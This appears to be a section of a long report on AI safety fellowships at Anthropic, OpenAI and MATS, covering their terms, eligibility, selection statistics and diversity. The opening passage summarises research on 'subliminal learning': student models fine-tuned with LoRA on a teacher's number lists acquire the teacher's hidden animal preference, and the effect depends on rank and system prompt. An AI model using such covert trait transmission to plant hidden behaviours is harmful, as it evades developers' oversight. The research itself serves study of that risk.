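Nief, Fu and colleagues report in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) that the strength of the effect depends heavily on the setting. They worked mainly with Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open model from Alibaba that the fellows had also used. They generated 10,000 number lists for each dataset and asked each student model 50 versions of the question about animals, 100 times each. They usually repeated the procedure with six different datasets.

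LoRA ("low-rank adaptation") is a cheap way to fine-tune a model. Full fine-tuning changes all of the model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves. LoRA leaves a weight matrix W₀ as it is and trains a small correction to it:

W = W₀ + (α/r)BA

The matrix B has r columns and the matrix A has r rows. The rank r limits how many independent directions the correction can use, and α sets its strength. The fellows used a rank of 8 for their open models. At that rank, they found the effect for only four animals: cats, penguins, pandas and the phoenix.

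Nief and colleagues varied the rank and got a curve shaped like an upside-down U. Before any training on numbers, Qwen's answers mentioned wolves 8.9% of the time. After training on lists from a wolf-loving teacher, the figures were as follows:

| Rank of the correction | Answers that mention wolves |
|---|---|
| 2 | 1.0% |
| 8 | 20.8% |
| 32 | 50.4% |
| 128 | 37.1% |
| 512 | 10.3% |

With full fine-tuning, the effect vanished. A plausible explanation is that a correction with very few directions can't learn the teacher's number patterns, while one with very many can learn them without changing anything else. In between, the student would learn the numbers through their entanglement with wolves, and so pick up the preference for wolves too.

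The effect also depends on the system prompt, the standing instruction that a model receives before the user's question. Qwen's default prompt tells the model that it is Qwen, created by Alibaba Cloud. Nief and colleagues trained a student at rank 8 under a prompt that called it ChatGPT instead. When asked about animals, the student mentioned wolves in 97.9% of its answers under that prompt and 0.9% under Qwen's default prompt. For students trained under the default prompt, they traced most of the effect to the computation at the word "Qwen". Applying the LoRA correction only at that word recovered most of the effect, while applying it everywhere else left very little.

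Nief and colleagues conclude that subliminal learning is a fragile artifact and an unstable way to transmit behaviour. Their results narrow the original finding, but "artifact" is too dismissive. They found the effect for more animals than the fellows had, including eagles, for which it was strong at LoRA rank 64 and only weak at rank 8. Developers also use LoRA all the time, so a fault that comes with it is still a practical problem. The fellows had found the effect most reliably in GPT-4o and the GPT-4.1 models, which they trained through OpenAI's fine-tuning service. OpenAI doesn't disclose how that service trains a model, so outsiders can't check whether the same explanation applies there.

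The study gives a good idea of what a trainee can do in a few months. An ordinary machine-learning engineer can generate the lists, filter them and fine-tune a small model, and the work fits easily into a budget of $10,000 a month. The hard part was thinking of the question and then ruling out the dull explanations, for instance by testing student models with a different base model. A good mentor can help a great deal with that. Another group did the systematic search through ranks and prompts eleven months later, and a four-month project will often have to leave such work to others. But Anthropic mentions this study in nearly every advertisement for the programme, so the typical fellow's paper is presumably less striking.

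### OpenAI's Safety Fellowship

OpenAI's fellowship, which it calls a pilot, runs from 14 September 2026 to 5 February 2027, almost 21 weeks. Its priority areas include safety evaluation, ethics, robustness, scalable mitigations, privacy-preserving safety methods, oversight of AI agents, and misuse that could do severe harm. Compared with Anthropic's areas, these lean towards problems that companies face with products already in use, and the list doesn't include interpretability or model organisms. OpenAI wants empirical work that is useful to the wider research community.

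Fellows can have a desk at Constellation in Berkeley, alongside other fellows, or work remotely. OpenAI's announcement mentions a monthly stipend and compute without giving amounts. Exame's *OpenAI lança programa de bolsas para engenheiros e pesquisadores* (2026) puts the stipend at $3,850 a week and the compute at up to $15,000 a month. The article seems to mistake Anthropic's compute budget for a stipend, so its figures may not be fully reliable. If they are right, OpenAI matched Anthropic's terms for mid-2026 exactly and will pay each fellow about $80,000 in total. Constellation handles applications for both programmes, which may be why the terms are the same.

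OpenAI promised to notify successful applicants by 25 July. As of early October 2026, three weeks into the programme, it does not appear to have published their names, number or projects. It is too early to expect results, but OpenAI's silence about who was chosen is a little more surprising, because it introduced its first class of Scholars publicly in 2018. Outsiders will find it hard to judge the pilot without knowing how many people took part.

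### The dispute over its timing

OpenAI announced the fellowship on 6 April 2026, a few hours after The New Yorker published an investigation by Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz. Farrow drew attention to the timing. The Next Web described what had happened to OpenAI's safety teams. The company created a "superalignment" team in mid-2023 and pledged it 20% of its compute over four years, but dissolved the team in May 2024 after both of its leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, had left. It disbanded the AGI Readiness team, which worked on preparing for much more capable AI, in October 2024, and the Mission Alignment team in February 2026, after 16 months.

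Farrow and Marantz also reported that OpenAI no longer listed safety among its most significant activities in its US tax filings. When they asked to speak to researchers working on existential safety (preventing catastrophes that could end humanity), a company representative replied, "What do you mean by existential safety? That's not, like, a thing."

OpenAI had not publicly answered the specific claims when The Next Web wrote about them. In its announcement of the fellowship, OpenAI wrote of supporting independent research and developing "the next generation of talent", but did not mention the closed teams.

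The Next Web points out that the fellowship puts outsiders to work on safety at arm's length and does not restore what OpenAI had closed, which is a more serious criticism than the timing of the announcement. If a hundred fellows each spent the full $15,000 a month until February, they would use about $7 million of compute, which must be a tiny fraction of the cost of a fifth of OpenAI's computing. An internal team can also test a model before its public release. But closing a well-known team doesn't end all the work it did. OpenAI still has an interpretability team, and it must employ safety researchers, since it offers mentors. The fellowship adds to that work, but outsiders can't tell how much of it is left.

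When Leike resigned, he wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". Anthropic now lists him as a mentor for its fellows.

### What outsiders cannot study

Anthropic said that all projects in the pilot would use public interfaces and open models. By 2026 it said that projects would "primarily" use them. OpenAI bans internal access without any such qualifier, but promises fellows credits and, "as appropriate", other resources.

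A researcher using a public interface can send a model text and read the reply, and can pay to fine-tune a copy of some models. The researcher can't see the weights or what happens inside the network. Researchers can see both in open models, but the labs' best models are not open. A fellow who wants to trace a model's reasoning step by step, as Hanna and Piotrowski's tool does, therefore has to study an open model and hope that the findings apply to the closed ones. Fellows also can't compare versions of a model from different stages of its training, which would be the natural way to find out when a bad behaviour appeared, and they can't see how a lab's staff use AI agents inside the company.

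Fellows mostly see a model when the public does, so the faults they find usually come too late to delay its release. Waters (2026), in *OpenAI Launches Safety Fellowship to Fund External AI Research*, notes that researchers on fellowships typically have no direct authority over product releases and that their work is generally advisory. He adds that OpenAI gave no details of how it would use the fellows' findings in decisions about its products. At Anthropic, at least one fellow's work, the method against jailbreaks, became part of the company's safeguards. A mentor on the staff can bring a fellow's results into the company even when the fellow has no internal access.

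The rule protects the labs' weights and training methods, since a fellow who leaves after four months may go straight to a competitor. It also protects the fellows, who can publish their work without leaving out important confidential details and can continue the project afterwards at a university or another lab. Outside researchers benefit too. Nief and colleagues could test the fellows' claim about Qwen, and narrow it, because anyone can download Qwen. If the fellows had found the effect only in an unreleased version of Claude, outside researchers could not have tested the claim themselves.

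These are good reasons to keep most projects outside, but Anthropic does let short-term researchers in through other programmes. It gives its Conceptual Reasoning Fellows access to frontier Claude models and the internal tools. Business Today reports that they and the parallel group of scientists work at its San Francisco headquarters on four-month contracts, for $100,000 to $167,000. In Anthropic's new residency for senior people, residents work with frontier models, preferably in its offices, in placements as short as six weeks. A short stay is evidently no obstacle. More likely, people who come to improve Claude need its internal tools for the job, while people who come to write a public paper can usually manage without them. It is still odd that an economist who spends four months making Claude better at economics sees more of the lab's tools than a safety fellow who spends the same four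 months looking for ways in which models fail.

### MATS and Google DeepMind

A MATS fellow can have a mentor from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, the UK's AI Security Institute, a non-profit such as Redwood Research or METR, or a think tank. Someone who wants to work on a question that no lab has much interest in is more likely to find a supervisor through MATS than in a lab's own fellowship. MATS is also one way to work with Google DeepMind's safety researchers without getting a job at the company.

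The programme is short and pays less than the labs' fellowships. The table compares them, with stipends converted to weekly rates and compute to monthly rates.

| Programme | Length | Stipend per week | Compute per month |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, pilot (March 2025) | 6 months | $2,100 | About $10,000, including other research costs |
| Anthropic, May and July 2026 | 4 months | $3,850 | About $15,000 |
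| Anthropic, January 2027 | 4 months | $4,615 (economics and policy track) | About $15,000 |
| OpenAI, September 2026 | Almost 21 weeks | $3,850 | Up to $15,000 |
| MATS, summer 2026 | 12 weeks | $1,250 | About $4,300 |
| MATS, autumn 2026 | 10 weeks | About $1,150 | $8,000 |
| MATS, winter 2027 | 12 weeks | About $1,480 | Up to $16,000 (technical tracks) |

MATS also provides housing, meals and travel, which are worth a lot in Berkeley or London, so the real gap in pay is smaller than the difference in stipends. But these benefits don't cover a mortgage elsewhere, so a mid-career engineer who has one may well choose a lab's fellowship for its higher stipend.

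Ten or twelve weeks is little time for research. In its call for summer 2026, MATS said that about 75% of fellows go on to a funded extension of six to twelve months. Those who stay spend about nine to fifteen months in the programme, far longer than either lab's fellowship lasts. The first twelve weeks therefore serve partly as a trial, in which fellow and mentor find out whether the project is worth continuing. Each fellow in that cohort also got a research manager to turn to besides the mentor. Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI mentions anything similar in its announcements.

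In 2026 MATS added its first autumn cohort, from 28 September to 4 December, as part of an expansion to three cohorts a year. With it came two new tracks, one on biosecurity and one for people who want to found organisations or build up the field. MATS had trained 446 fellows with more than 100 mentors in the four years before that expansion. Anthropic took in more than 200 fellows in well under two years. MATS's compute budget has grown faster than its number of cohorts. For the winter of 2027, it offers technical fellows up to almost four times as much compute funding per month as it gave the summer cohort a few months earlier, and slightly more than Anthropic or OpenAI provides.

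## Who may apply and who is chosen

OpenAI's Residency requires no degree, and Anthropic's fellows need no PhD. Other requirements exclude far more people, especially having permission to work in an eligible country and being free to work full-time for several months. The table compares the written rules.

| Programme | Right to work | Place | Time | Skills and credentials |
|---|---|---|---|---|
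| OpenAI Scholars, 2018 | US work authorisation | Remote, in a US time zone | Full-time | Member of an underrepresented group; Python, some calculus and linear algebra |
| OpenAI Residency, 2024 | OpenAI helps with authorisation | San Francisco | Full-time, no other post or course | No degree; mathematics and coding at the standard of staff |
| Anthropic Fellows, mid-2026 | Needed for the US, UK or Canada; no visa sponsorship | Shared workspace or remote, in one of the three countries | 40 hours a week | Fluent Python, strong technical background; no PhD |
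| OpenAI Safety Fellowship, 2026 | Details in the application form | Berkeley or remote | Almost 21 weeks | References; no specific credentials |
| MATS, summer 2026 | Visas for the US, no visa help for the UK | Berkeley or London, remote in some cases | 40 hours a week, rarely 20 | Aged 18 or over; no safety experience needed |

### Permission to work

Scholars could study from home, but only in a US time zone and with permission to work in the United States. According to OpenAI's introduction of Munashe Shumba, a member of the first class, he is originally from Zimbabwe, and by 2018 he had a degree from Brown University and had worked at Goldman Sachs and Google. Someone equally able who had stayed in Zimbabwe could not have applied. OpenAI gave no reason for the rule, though paying people in one country is simpler.

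Anthropic's pilot was for people who could work in the US or the UK, with case-by-case exceptions. Anthropic has since added Canada, but fellows have to stay in the country where they have permission to work, and the company says it can't currently sponsor their visas. The three countries have about 5% of the world's population. Most engineers in India, Brazil or the European Union therefore can't take part, though a foreign student who already has permission to work full-time in one of the three countries can. Anthropic does sponsor visas for its permanent staff, but probably can't for fellows because they are not employees and so have no employer to sponsor them.

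The non-profit MATS avoids this problem. According to *Summer 2026*, its guide for applicants, MATS counts as a scientific and educational programme and provides J-1 visas, which the US issues to exchange visitors. It offers no visa support for London, so people who can't get a US visa can use the London office only if they already have the right to work in the UK. Anthropic could presumably arrange J-1 visas through a partner organisation if it wanted fellows from more countries.

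OpenAI's Residency is the most open of the labs' programmes to people who need work authorisation, because residents are employees and OpenAI helps them with the process. However, they have to move to San Francisco.

### Time and place

A remote programme suits people who can't move, but it doesn't help those who can't work full-time. A parent who has to collect children at three o'clock would struggle with any of the labs' programmes. Anthropic's pilot was open to people with coursework or other obligations, as long as they could still spend 40 hours a week on research. MATS sometimes lets exceptionally strong candidates work 20 hours a week, and many of its mentors are open to remote work for people with family obligations. However, a MATS fellow who needs a J-1 visa can't work part-time in Berkeley.

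The Residency has the strictest conditions. OpenAI wants residents in the office from Monday to Wednesday, and they can't be enrolled as students during the programme. Academics have to take formal leave from their posts. Hehir, who runs the programme, advised people who would not be free until late the following year to wait before applying. Residents with families may therefore have to move them across the country or leave them behind, for a six-month programme that may not lead to a job.

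Participants also need to be available at short notice. OpenAI's first Safety Fellows could learn they had been accepted as late as seven weeks before the start, which is too late for anyone who must give their employer three months' notice.

Applying can take a lot of time. In *My MATS 11.0 application experience* (2026), a recent graduate in mathematics and computer science describes applying for the autumn 2026 cohort. The first form took about two hours. The second round came a week later and allowed about a week for two tests of an hour and a half each and separate essays for each group of mentors. The graduate applied to nine groups, answered 14 questions in about 4,500 words and spent 20 to 25 hours on the essays alone. Preparing for an interview took another ten hours. The whole application took 35 to 40 hours, which the graduate thinks a more selective applicant could cut to 24.

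Someone with a full-time job and small children would struggle to spare 25 hours in one week. MATS then wanted an answer within a few days. To join the ten-week programme, the graduate had to drop out of a master's degree they were about to start at Carnegie Mellon University and cancel their housing.

### Technical tests

The first Scholars class had modest technical requirements. OpenAI asked applicants to be comfortable with Python and to understand one article on calculus and one on linear algebra, though it said they could brush up on both subjects. It warned that people with a weaker background would have less time for deep learning.

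Residents need a good knowledge of linear algebra, statistics and probability before they start. OpenAI tests every candidate in mathematics and coding, whichever team they might join. Hehir recommended practising on LeetCode and similar websites, which offer programming puzzles like those in technology company interviews. If practice helps as much as her advice implies, the test partly measures how much time candidates had to practise.

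OpenAI formally requires neither a degree nor work experience for its Residency, but Hehir said it looks for people with "somewhat established careers in research", and that she likes to see publications, talks and a portfolio of code. A self-taught programmer may therefore apply but will have few of these qualifications.

Anthropic's wording has changed in a similar direction. When it announced the pilot, it gave education from a top programme and competition awards as examples of technical excellence. In its latest call, Anthropic says applicants need no PhD, earlier machine-learning experience or published papers, and that it cares much more about their ability to do research than about credentials. Rumage notes, however, that relevant work experience improves an applicant's chances. Selection for the mid-2026 cohorts began with a check of the application and references, followed by technical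 assessments and interviews, and ended with a research discussion.

### Judging promise

OpenAI used three criteria to choose its first scholars: technical skills; self-motivation and communication; and "impact on you", or how much difference the grant would make to the applicant. The last is unusual because it favours people with few other options, whereas people with strong technical skills usually have some. A software engineer at a large company can probably afford to take a few months off to study. An equally motivated applicant with a worse-paid job can't, but may also have had less chance to learn to program well.

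OpenAI checked each application against a standard list of criteria to make the process as fair as possible. It described the chosen scholars as people with strong technical aptitude, interesting personal stories and initiative, but did not mention the criterion "impact on you", meaning the programme's effect on the scholar. The class included Christine Payne, who had been co-valedictorian at Princeton, and Sophia Arakelyan, a ballerina who became a journalist after an injury and had already completed some machine-learning projects. Payne would surely have found a way into the field without OpenAI's help. OpenAI did not publish how it weighted the criteria, so it is hard to know whether "impact on you" decided many cases.

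The safety fellowships ask about motivation instead. Anthropic wants fellows who care about reducing catastrophic risks from advanced AI. In the pilot, it also wanted people who were excited about doing safety research afterwards, with any employer. The mid-2026 posting describes a good candidate as someone interested in a full-time role at Anthropic. That might reasonably discourage a researcher who plans to return to a university or join a government institute, although Anthropic encourages people to apply even if they don't meet every criterion.

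Anthropic, OpenAI's Safety Fellowship and MATS all ask for references. These are useful because a former supervisor has seen an applicant work for months. But people who taught themselves machine learning may have nobody who can vouch for their research. The graduate who applied to MATS suspects that a mathematics paper written with a well-known researcher helped the application.

MATS also tries to test research judgement directly. Candidates for its empirical track (experimental work on AI models) read about a fictional AI-related scenario, think of possible explanations and decide which follow-ups to prioritise. In the graduate's view, the test rewards people who don't become overconfident or get distracted by irrelevant details.

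### Finding a mentor

An applicant can pass every test and still be rejected because no suitable mentor is free. Hehir looks for teams at OpenAI whose work resembles a candidate's past work. Anthropic matches fellows with mentors after admitting them. MATS leaves more of the decision to the mentors, who work alone or in groups called streams, each with its own research agenda. Applicants choose streams, and the mentors in each stream decide which applicants they want.

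Eight of the nine streams the graduate applied to rejected the application. The ninth, OpenAI's safety team, held a 25-minute interview, in which the graduate presented a paper received the day before and discussed research interests. The team made an offer within days. OpenAI's own Safety Fellowship had earlier rejected the same person, although both programmes had mentors from the company. The two programmes may have used different reviewers and criteria, and the graduate thinks the essay for the safety team was the main reason for the interview.

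Some applicants have several offers to choose from. In *My experience applying to MATS 6.0*, a candidate for an earlier cohort with 40 mentors reports that 12 invited them to interview and five made offers. That was unusual for the cohort, and the candidate turned down all five offers for another opportunity.

### Acceptance rates

OpenAI received over 700 applications for the eight places in its first Scholars class, so it accepted at most 1.1% of applicants. For the second class, it accepted 1.5%, with 550 applicants for eight places. OpenAI began reviewing the 2018 applications and filling places more than two weeks before the deadline, so people who heard about the programme late may have competed for fewer than eight places.

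Anthropic and OpenAI do not appear to have published how many people apply to the Anthropic Fellows Program or the OpenAI Safety Fellowship. Hehir said only that the Residency posting is "a very popular application". The Residency has around 30 places a year, so it would need 3,000 applicants to match the acceptance rate of the first Scholars class.

Much more is known about MATS, thanks to *MATS fellow selection* (2026), a set of 31 statistical analyses dated 10 May 2026. It names no author, but whoever wrote it evidently had access to internal records, because it uses applications, test scores and mentors' ratings from several cohorts. It is not on MATS's website, and MATS doesn't seem to have endorsed it publicly. It gives the summer 2026 cohort as about 120 fellows and 100 mentors, which matches MATS's announcement. The text sometimes contradicts the tables, which are more reliable but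 have not been independently checked.

The part called *How many applicants made it to each stage?* follows the applicants for summer 2026:

| Stage | Applicants | Share of all applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Applied | 2,203 | 100% |
| Passed the first screening | 1,991 | 90.4% |
| Reached the mentors' review | 804 | 36.5% |
| Got a test, an interview or a ranking from a stream | 519 | 23.6% |
| Got a ranking from at least one stream | 189 | 8.6% |
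| Received an offer | 126 | 5.7% |

Language models did much of the early work. One screened out applicants who clearly fell short, and another scored the rest according to written rubrics. MATS forbids applicants to use language models in their applications unless a test or form explicitly allows it. For the empirical track, the score was

score = 0.50R + 0.35T + 0.15S

where R stands for research skills, T for technical skills and S for soft skills. MATS multiplied R by 0.85 if the applicant's research was in an adjacent field and by 0.60 if it was in a distant one. An applicant from a distant field who did equally well on all three parts would therefore lose a fifth of the total score. Relevant experience probably does help in a ten-week project, but the discount makes it harder to enter from another science, even though MATS says that it requires no background in AI safety.

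MATS's 5.7% acceptance rate doesn't mean it is easier to get into than Scholars was. Anyone who belonged to an underrepresented group and knew some Python could apply to Scholars, so it presumably attracted many people who were just curious. Most applicants to MATS want to become researchers. Many also apply to several programmes, so the share of applicants who get a place somewhere is higher than any one programme's acceptance rate.

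### How well selection predicts performance

A selection process can predict whom mentors will choose without predicting who will do good research. The MATS analysis has data on both.

*Did the 10.0 selection pipeline work?* measures how well the application score predicted which applicants the streams ranked. It uses the AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen ranked applicant had a higher score than a randomly chosen unranked one. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect. The AUC was 0.82 for all applicants to the empirical track, but this overstates the score's value because MATS had used the score to decide whom the streams would see. Among applicants who reached the mentors' review, it was 0.68. The score was good at removing the weakest applicants but much less useful for distinguishing between the rest.

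MATS has used coding tests from CodeSignal, a company that assesses programmers. In three earlier cohorts, applicants with higher scores were more likely to get in, with an AUC between 0.70 and 0.78. But among admitted fellows, the scores barely correlated with mentors' ratings of their work. *Does the CodeSignal paradox replicate across cohorts?* infers that the test measures something that assessors like in an application but that doesn't predict how well fellows do research, and recommends that MATS drop the test or give it less weight.

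The data are too limited to support that conclusion. Mentors rated only the people who got in, and most of those could code well. A weak coder would have got in only with some other strength, such as excellent research experience, which would also have raised the mentor's rating. Both effects can hide a real relationship between coding skill and ratings. To find out how well the test predicts performance, MATS would have to admit some people regardless of their scores and see how they do.

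MATS came close to doing this in summer 2026, when it sent 14 applicants to the mentors' review because of their coding results, although their overall scores were too low. Streams ranked five of them, but none of the 14 lowest-scoring applicants who had got through on their overall scores. So MATS used the coding test to find people whom the main score had missed, but the numbers are tiny, and a mentor's ranking is only a prediction. For the autumn cohort, MATS gave the graduate a different coding test, on checking the output of language models. The graduate scored 435 out of 600, apparently well below most others, and got in anyway.

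Mentors' ratings are the closest thing in the data to a measure of fellows' performance. *What application features predict mentor-eval scores?* compares these ratings with everything MATS knew from the applications, including education, coding scores and, for the later cohorts, reviewers' scores for publications and motivation. R², the share of the variation in ratings that these features account for, was 0.08 for 57 fellows in one cohort, 0.34 for 67 in the next and 0.26 for 55 in the one after that.

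Even these figures probably overstate how well the same features would predict the ratings of new fellows. With so few people, meaningless features will match some of the differences in ratings by chance. The analysis used about five features for the first cohort and nine for the other two. Random numbers in their place would on average have produced values of about 0.09, 0.14 and 0.17. So MATS learned essentially nothing from the features about the first cohort, a moderate amount about the second, and something in between about the third.

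However, the fellows had all passed the same filters, so the features would probably predict more if MATS could test them on all its applicants. The ratings are also imprecise, so no application form could predict them perfectly. Mentors rated fellows on research execution, knowledge of AI safety and other qualities, but gave each fellow similar marks on all of them, which suggests that they mostly recorded a general impression.

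Another comparison uses a take-home test that Anthropic designed for a large group of mentors at MATS. Among 87 applicants who took it, the correlation between application scores and test results was 0.05, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.17 to 0.26. This sample, too, left out people with low scores. The result rules out a strong relationship in this group but is compatible with a modest one.

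Of the different kinds of reference, those from people at AI safety organisations were most clearly associated with selection. They also slightly predicted mentors' ratings, though mostly because the same applicants were strong in other ways. The analysis recommends drawing mentors' attention to these references. That might improve selection a little, but it would also favour people who have already worked in the field over the newcomers these programmes are meant to bring in.

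### Chance among the finalists

A simple model gives an idea of what such imperfect selection can achieve. Suppose that applicants' scores and their later performance both follow a bell curve, with a correlation r of 0.5 between them. A programme accepts the share p of applicants with the highest scores. On average, those people will perform better than the average applicant by

r × φ(z) / p

standard deviations, where z is the lowest accepted score and φ(z) is the height of the standard bell curve at that point. If a programme takes 5.7% of its applicants, as MATS did, the advantage is about 1.0 standard deviation. At 1.1%, the rate for the first Scholars class, it is about 1.3. Selection therefore does a lot of good on average, but being five times as selective adds rather little.

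In the model, only about 32 of the 126 MATS applicants who would have performed best are also among the 126 with the highest scores, so the programme would miss the rest. If MATS had drawn lots among all 2,203 applicants, it would have picked about seven of them. The figure of 32 depends on the assumed correlation, and the true one could be higher or lower, but with any plausible value a programme would reject most of the people who would have done best.

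Mentors also look for different things. At MATS, interpretability streams gave much weight to mathematics and research skills, while control and oversight streams preferred software engineering and soft skills. An applicant can therefore be near the top for one stream and ordinary for another. The graduate's eight rejections and one offer may reflect such differences as well as luck, but one person's results aren't enough to tell how much each mattered.

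It makes sense to apply to more than one programme and not to read much into a single rejection. People who had applied to MATS before did better than first-time applicants, mostly because more of them got through the early stages. They may have improved since their first application, or the weaker ones may not have reapplied.

Programmes could also take up less of applicants' time in the last steps of selection. In summer 2026, 678 people reached the mentors' review at MATS without receiving an offer. If each spent only ten hours on the application, together they spent more than three years of full-time work. A lottery among the finalists would probably lower the quality of those chosen only slightly and would make long essays unnecessary, though mentors will understandably want to choose the people they have to supervise for months.

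## Whether the programmes make the field more diverse

In its 2018 call for Scholars, OpenAI described diversity as "core to AI having a positive effect on the world" and as necessary for advanced systems to benefit everyone. This combines three claims. The first is that fairness requires giving people from all groups a real chance at well-paid and influential work. The second is that a more varied workforce may notice harms that a uniform one would miss. The third is that, for the sake of legitimacy, people from a few similar backgrounds should not make all the decisions about a technology that affects everyone.

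Fairness depends on whether the field was keeping capable people out, not on what the newcomers go on to build. According to Synced's *OpenAI Scholars Initiative Promotes Diversity in AI*, Nadja Rhodes had applied to several companies' AI residencies without success before OpenAI accepted her. Her case alone proves little, since the residencies must have rejected most applicants of every background. Larissa Schiavo, who led Scholars, suggested to Synced that people of colour are more likely to become engineers than to spend five years on a PhD, so a field that recruits mainly from doctoral programmes will overlook many of them. Six of the first eight scholars were women, and none was a white man. OpenAI made access fairer for those eight people, whether or not it changed the field.

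Legitimacy is much harder to get from a training programme. A Black engineer at an AI lab does not represent Black Americans, who didn't choose her and can't vote her out. All the scholars had permission to work in the United States, which most of the people affected by AI do not have. A varied staff may lead the public to trust a lab more, but people need laws, regulators or some kind of public consultation to have a say in what it does. A programme can help a little by teaching people from more communities enough about the technology to argue about it, including people who never work for a lab.

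### Who notices a harm

The claim about harms is the easiest to test. In *Whose View of Safety?*, Rastogi, Teh and colleagues (2025), who all work at Google DeepMind or Google Research, asked 637 people to judge 1,000 AI-generated images, each shown with its prompt. They recruited the participants through Prolific, a website for paid studies, and balanced the group across 30 combinations of gender, age and ethnicity. Each participant rated about 50 images on a five-point scale, once for how harmful they found the image and once for how harmful they thought others would find it.

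Women tended to see more harm than men did. The probability that a woman gave a higher score than a man was 0.55, where 0.5 would mean no difference. It was 0.57 for Black raters compared with White raters, and 0.503 for the youngest group compared with the oldest, so age hardly mattered. When people estimated the harm to others, the probability fell to 0.52 for gender and 0.53 for ethnicity.

These differences are small, and people within each group also disagreed a great deal. They matter more in practice because companies often have only three to five people rate an image. Rastogi and colleagues simulated this by comparing the verdicts of five raters drawn at random from one group with those of five drawn from everyone else. They did this 100 times and counted the images on which the verdicts differed in at least half the draws. Of the 450 images in the "bias" category, South Asian, Latino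 and Black raters flagged between 24 and 28 that the other raters considered safe, so a panel without such raters would miss about one in eighteen.

Five raters trained in safety policy had already judged the same images, and by majority vote they called 24% unsafe. They missed many of the biased images that the diverse group caught, but did better than that group on sexually explicit ones. Two automated classifiers also missed many of the biased images. However, Rastogi and colleagues did not know the trained raters' gender or ethnicity, so the difference could come from the policy training rather than from who the raters were. The researchers had also chosen images on which earlier raters were split, so ordinary images would cause less disagreement.

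Homan, Serapio-García and colleagues (2023) did something similar with text in *Intersectionality in Conversational AI Safety*, asking 252 raters in the US and India to judge 1,340 conversations in which people had tried to provoke a chatbot. In one, a person suggests looking for "the lynching tree", and the chatbot cheerfully promises to be there when they get back. Of the 23 Black raters, 16 called this unsafe, compared with 9 of the 25 White raters. Homan and colleagues chose this conversation as an illustration, so it doesn't measure the average gap, but it shows how a gap can arise, because the reply looks harmless to anyone who doesn't think of the history. Across the whole dataset, ethnicity and gender had a strong combined effect on ratings, particularly among South Asian and East Asian women.

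### Whether a varied staff changes the product

None of these raters needed a job at an AI lab to take part. Rastogi and colleagues paid each of the 637 participants $22.50, or about $14,300 in total, which is less than OpenAI paid a single scholar in 2018. A lab whose researchers all came from the same background could still pay outsiders for a wide range of opinions.

Another, more basic objection is that employees mostly build what their managers and customers want, whatever their own background. Judging by their titles, none of the seven projects from the 2020 class of Scholars was about how AI treats different groups of people. There is nothing wrong with that, since a programme that expected a Black engineer to study racial bias when she would rather work on robots would be less fair to her.

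The best reply is that raters only answer the questions they are given, so someone inside the company still has to suspect a problem, pay for the test and argue for a fix. Synced describes a 2018 study in which researchers from MIT and Microsoft tested facial-recognition software from Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Megvii. The software was right 99.6% of the time for light-skinned men but only 65–80% of the time for dark-skinned women. People with ordinary views of harm would see that as a fault. The companies only had to check for it, and a team that includes dark-skinned women is presumably more likely to think of doing so.

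Rastogi and colleagues tried replacing both kinds of people with a small language model from Google, which they told to answer as, for example, an Asian woman of a particular age. The correlation between its scores and the real people's was 0.23, up from 0.02 when they didn't specify a group. A larger model would probably do better, but 0.23 is far too low for a lab to rely on.

The reply works only if the people who notice a problem have some influence, and a trainee on a three-month stipend has very little. Some will gain it later if they stay and are promoted. Palazzolo reports in *OpenAI's Female Staff Complain of Gender Disparity After Murati Exit* that the departures of chief technology officer Mira Murati and Lilian Weng, who headed safety systems, worried some of the women who remained at OpenAI, who felt that management wasn't doing enough to promote and retain women. The account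 relies on two former employees, so it is hard to know how widespread the feeling was. Still, if women leave before they reach senior posts, recruiting more female trainees may do little to change a lab's decisions.

There is good evidence that labs should test their systems with a varied group of people. They plausibly also need variety among the staff who decide what to test, but training programmes help with that only indirectly and after some years.

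### Who works in AI

Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) tracks the gender of people who publish AI research or release models and datasets. In the United States, 27.7% of them were women in 2025. Among the 21 countries covered, which do not include China, the share ranged from 17.5% in Japan to 32.3% in Saudi Arabia. The share has been flat in almost every country since 2010.

The table compares that figure with women's share at other career stages in the US. The graduate figures come from Stanford HAI's education chapter and the hiring figures from LinkedIn, as compiled in WomenTech Network's *Women in AI Statistics 2026* (2026).

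| Group in the United States | Women's share |
|---|---|
| Bachelor's graduates in fields related to AI software, 2024 | 27% |
| Master's graduates in the same fields, 2024 | 36% |
| New PhDs in the same fields, 2024 | 31% |
| AI authors and inventors, 2025 | 27.7% |
| People hired into AI jobs, 2025 | 26% |
| People hired as "Head of AI", 2025 | 20% |
| People hired as "Member of Technical Staff", 2025 | 18% |

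Most of the gap already exists at the bachelor's level, before anyone is likely to apply to a lab's programme. Women earn nearly 60% of all US degrees but only about a quarter of the bachelor's degrees in these fields. The share then stays roughly level until the last two rows. "Member of Technical Staff" is a common title for researchers and engineers at AI labs, so the drop to 18% suggests that labs lose women who are already in the field. The drop doesn't extend to junior jobs across the industry, since women hold 29% of entry-level AI jobs at AI companies, according to The Persistent.

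There is less data on ethnicity. Stanford HAI compares students in fields related to AI software with all US graduates. Black, Hispanic, Native American and Pacific Islander students are underrepresented at every level from associate's degree to PhD. White students are also slightly underrepresented, except among PhDs. Asian students are overrepresented, most at master's level. Stanford HAI gives no comparable breakdown for the authors and inventors.

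Counting by country of origin changes which groups appear to be missing from the field. In 2024, 55% of the new PhDs in AI software fields at US universities were not US residents. City AM's *China overtakes UK in AI talent race* reports that nine of the ten most common undergraduate universities among researchers at a leading AI conference in 2025 were in China. The Star's *'Basically a Chinese racket'* (2026) reports that about 32% of papers at another conference came from institutions in the United States and more than 42% from institutions in mainland China. These shares are based on where researchers work, so a Chinese researcher at Stanford counts as American.

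Sub-Saharan Africa has about 15% of the world's population but produced 0.8% of the AI publications in Stanford HAI's database in 2024, or 1.3% of those with a known country. The gap is too large to be explained by the database's limits, which are that it covers only publications in English and misses some African journals. The number of AI researchers moving to the United States has fallen by about 89% since 2017, according to The Decoder's *Stanford's AI Index 2026 shows rapid progress, growing safety concerns*. A US lab that recruits only people with permission to work in the country therefore draws on a pool that fewer foreigners are joining.

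### Who works in AI safety

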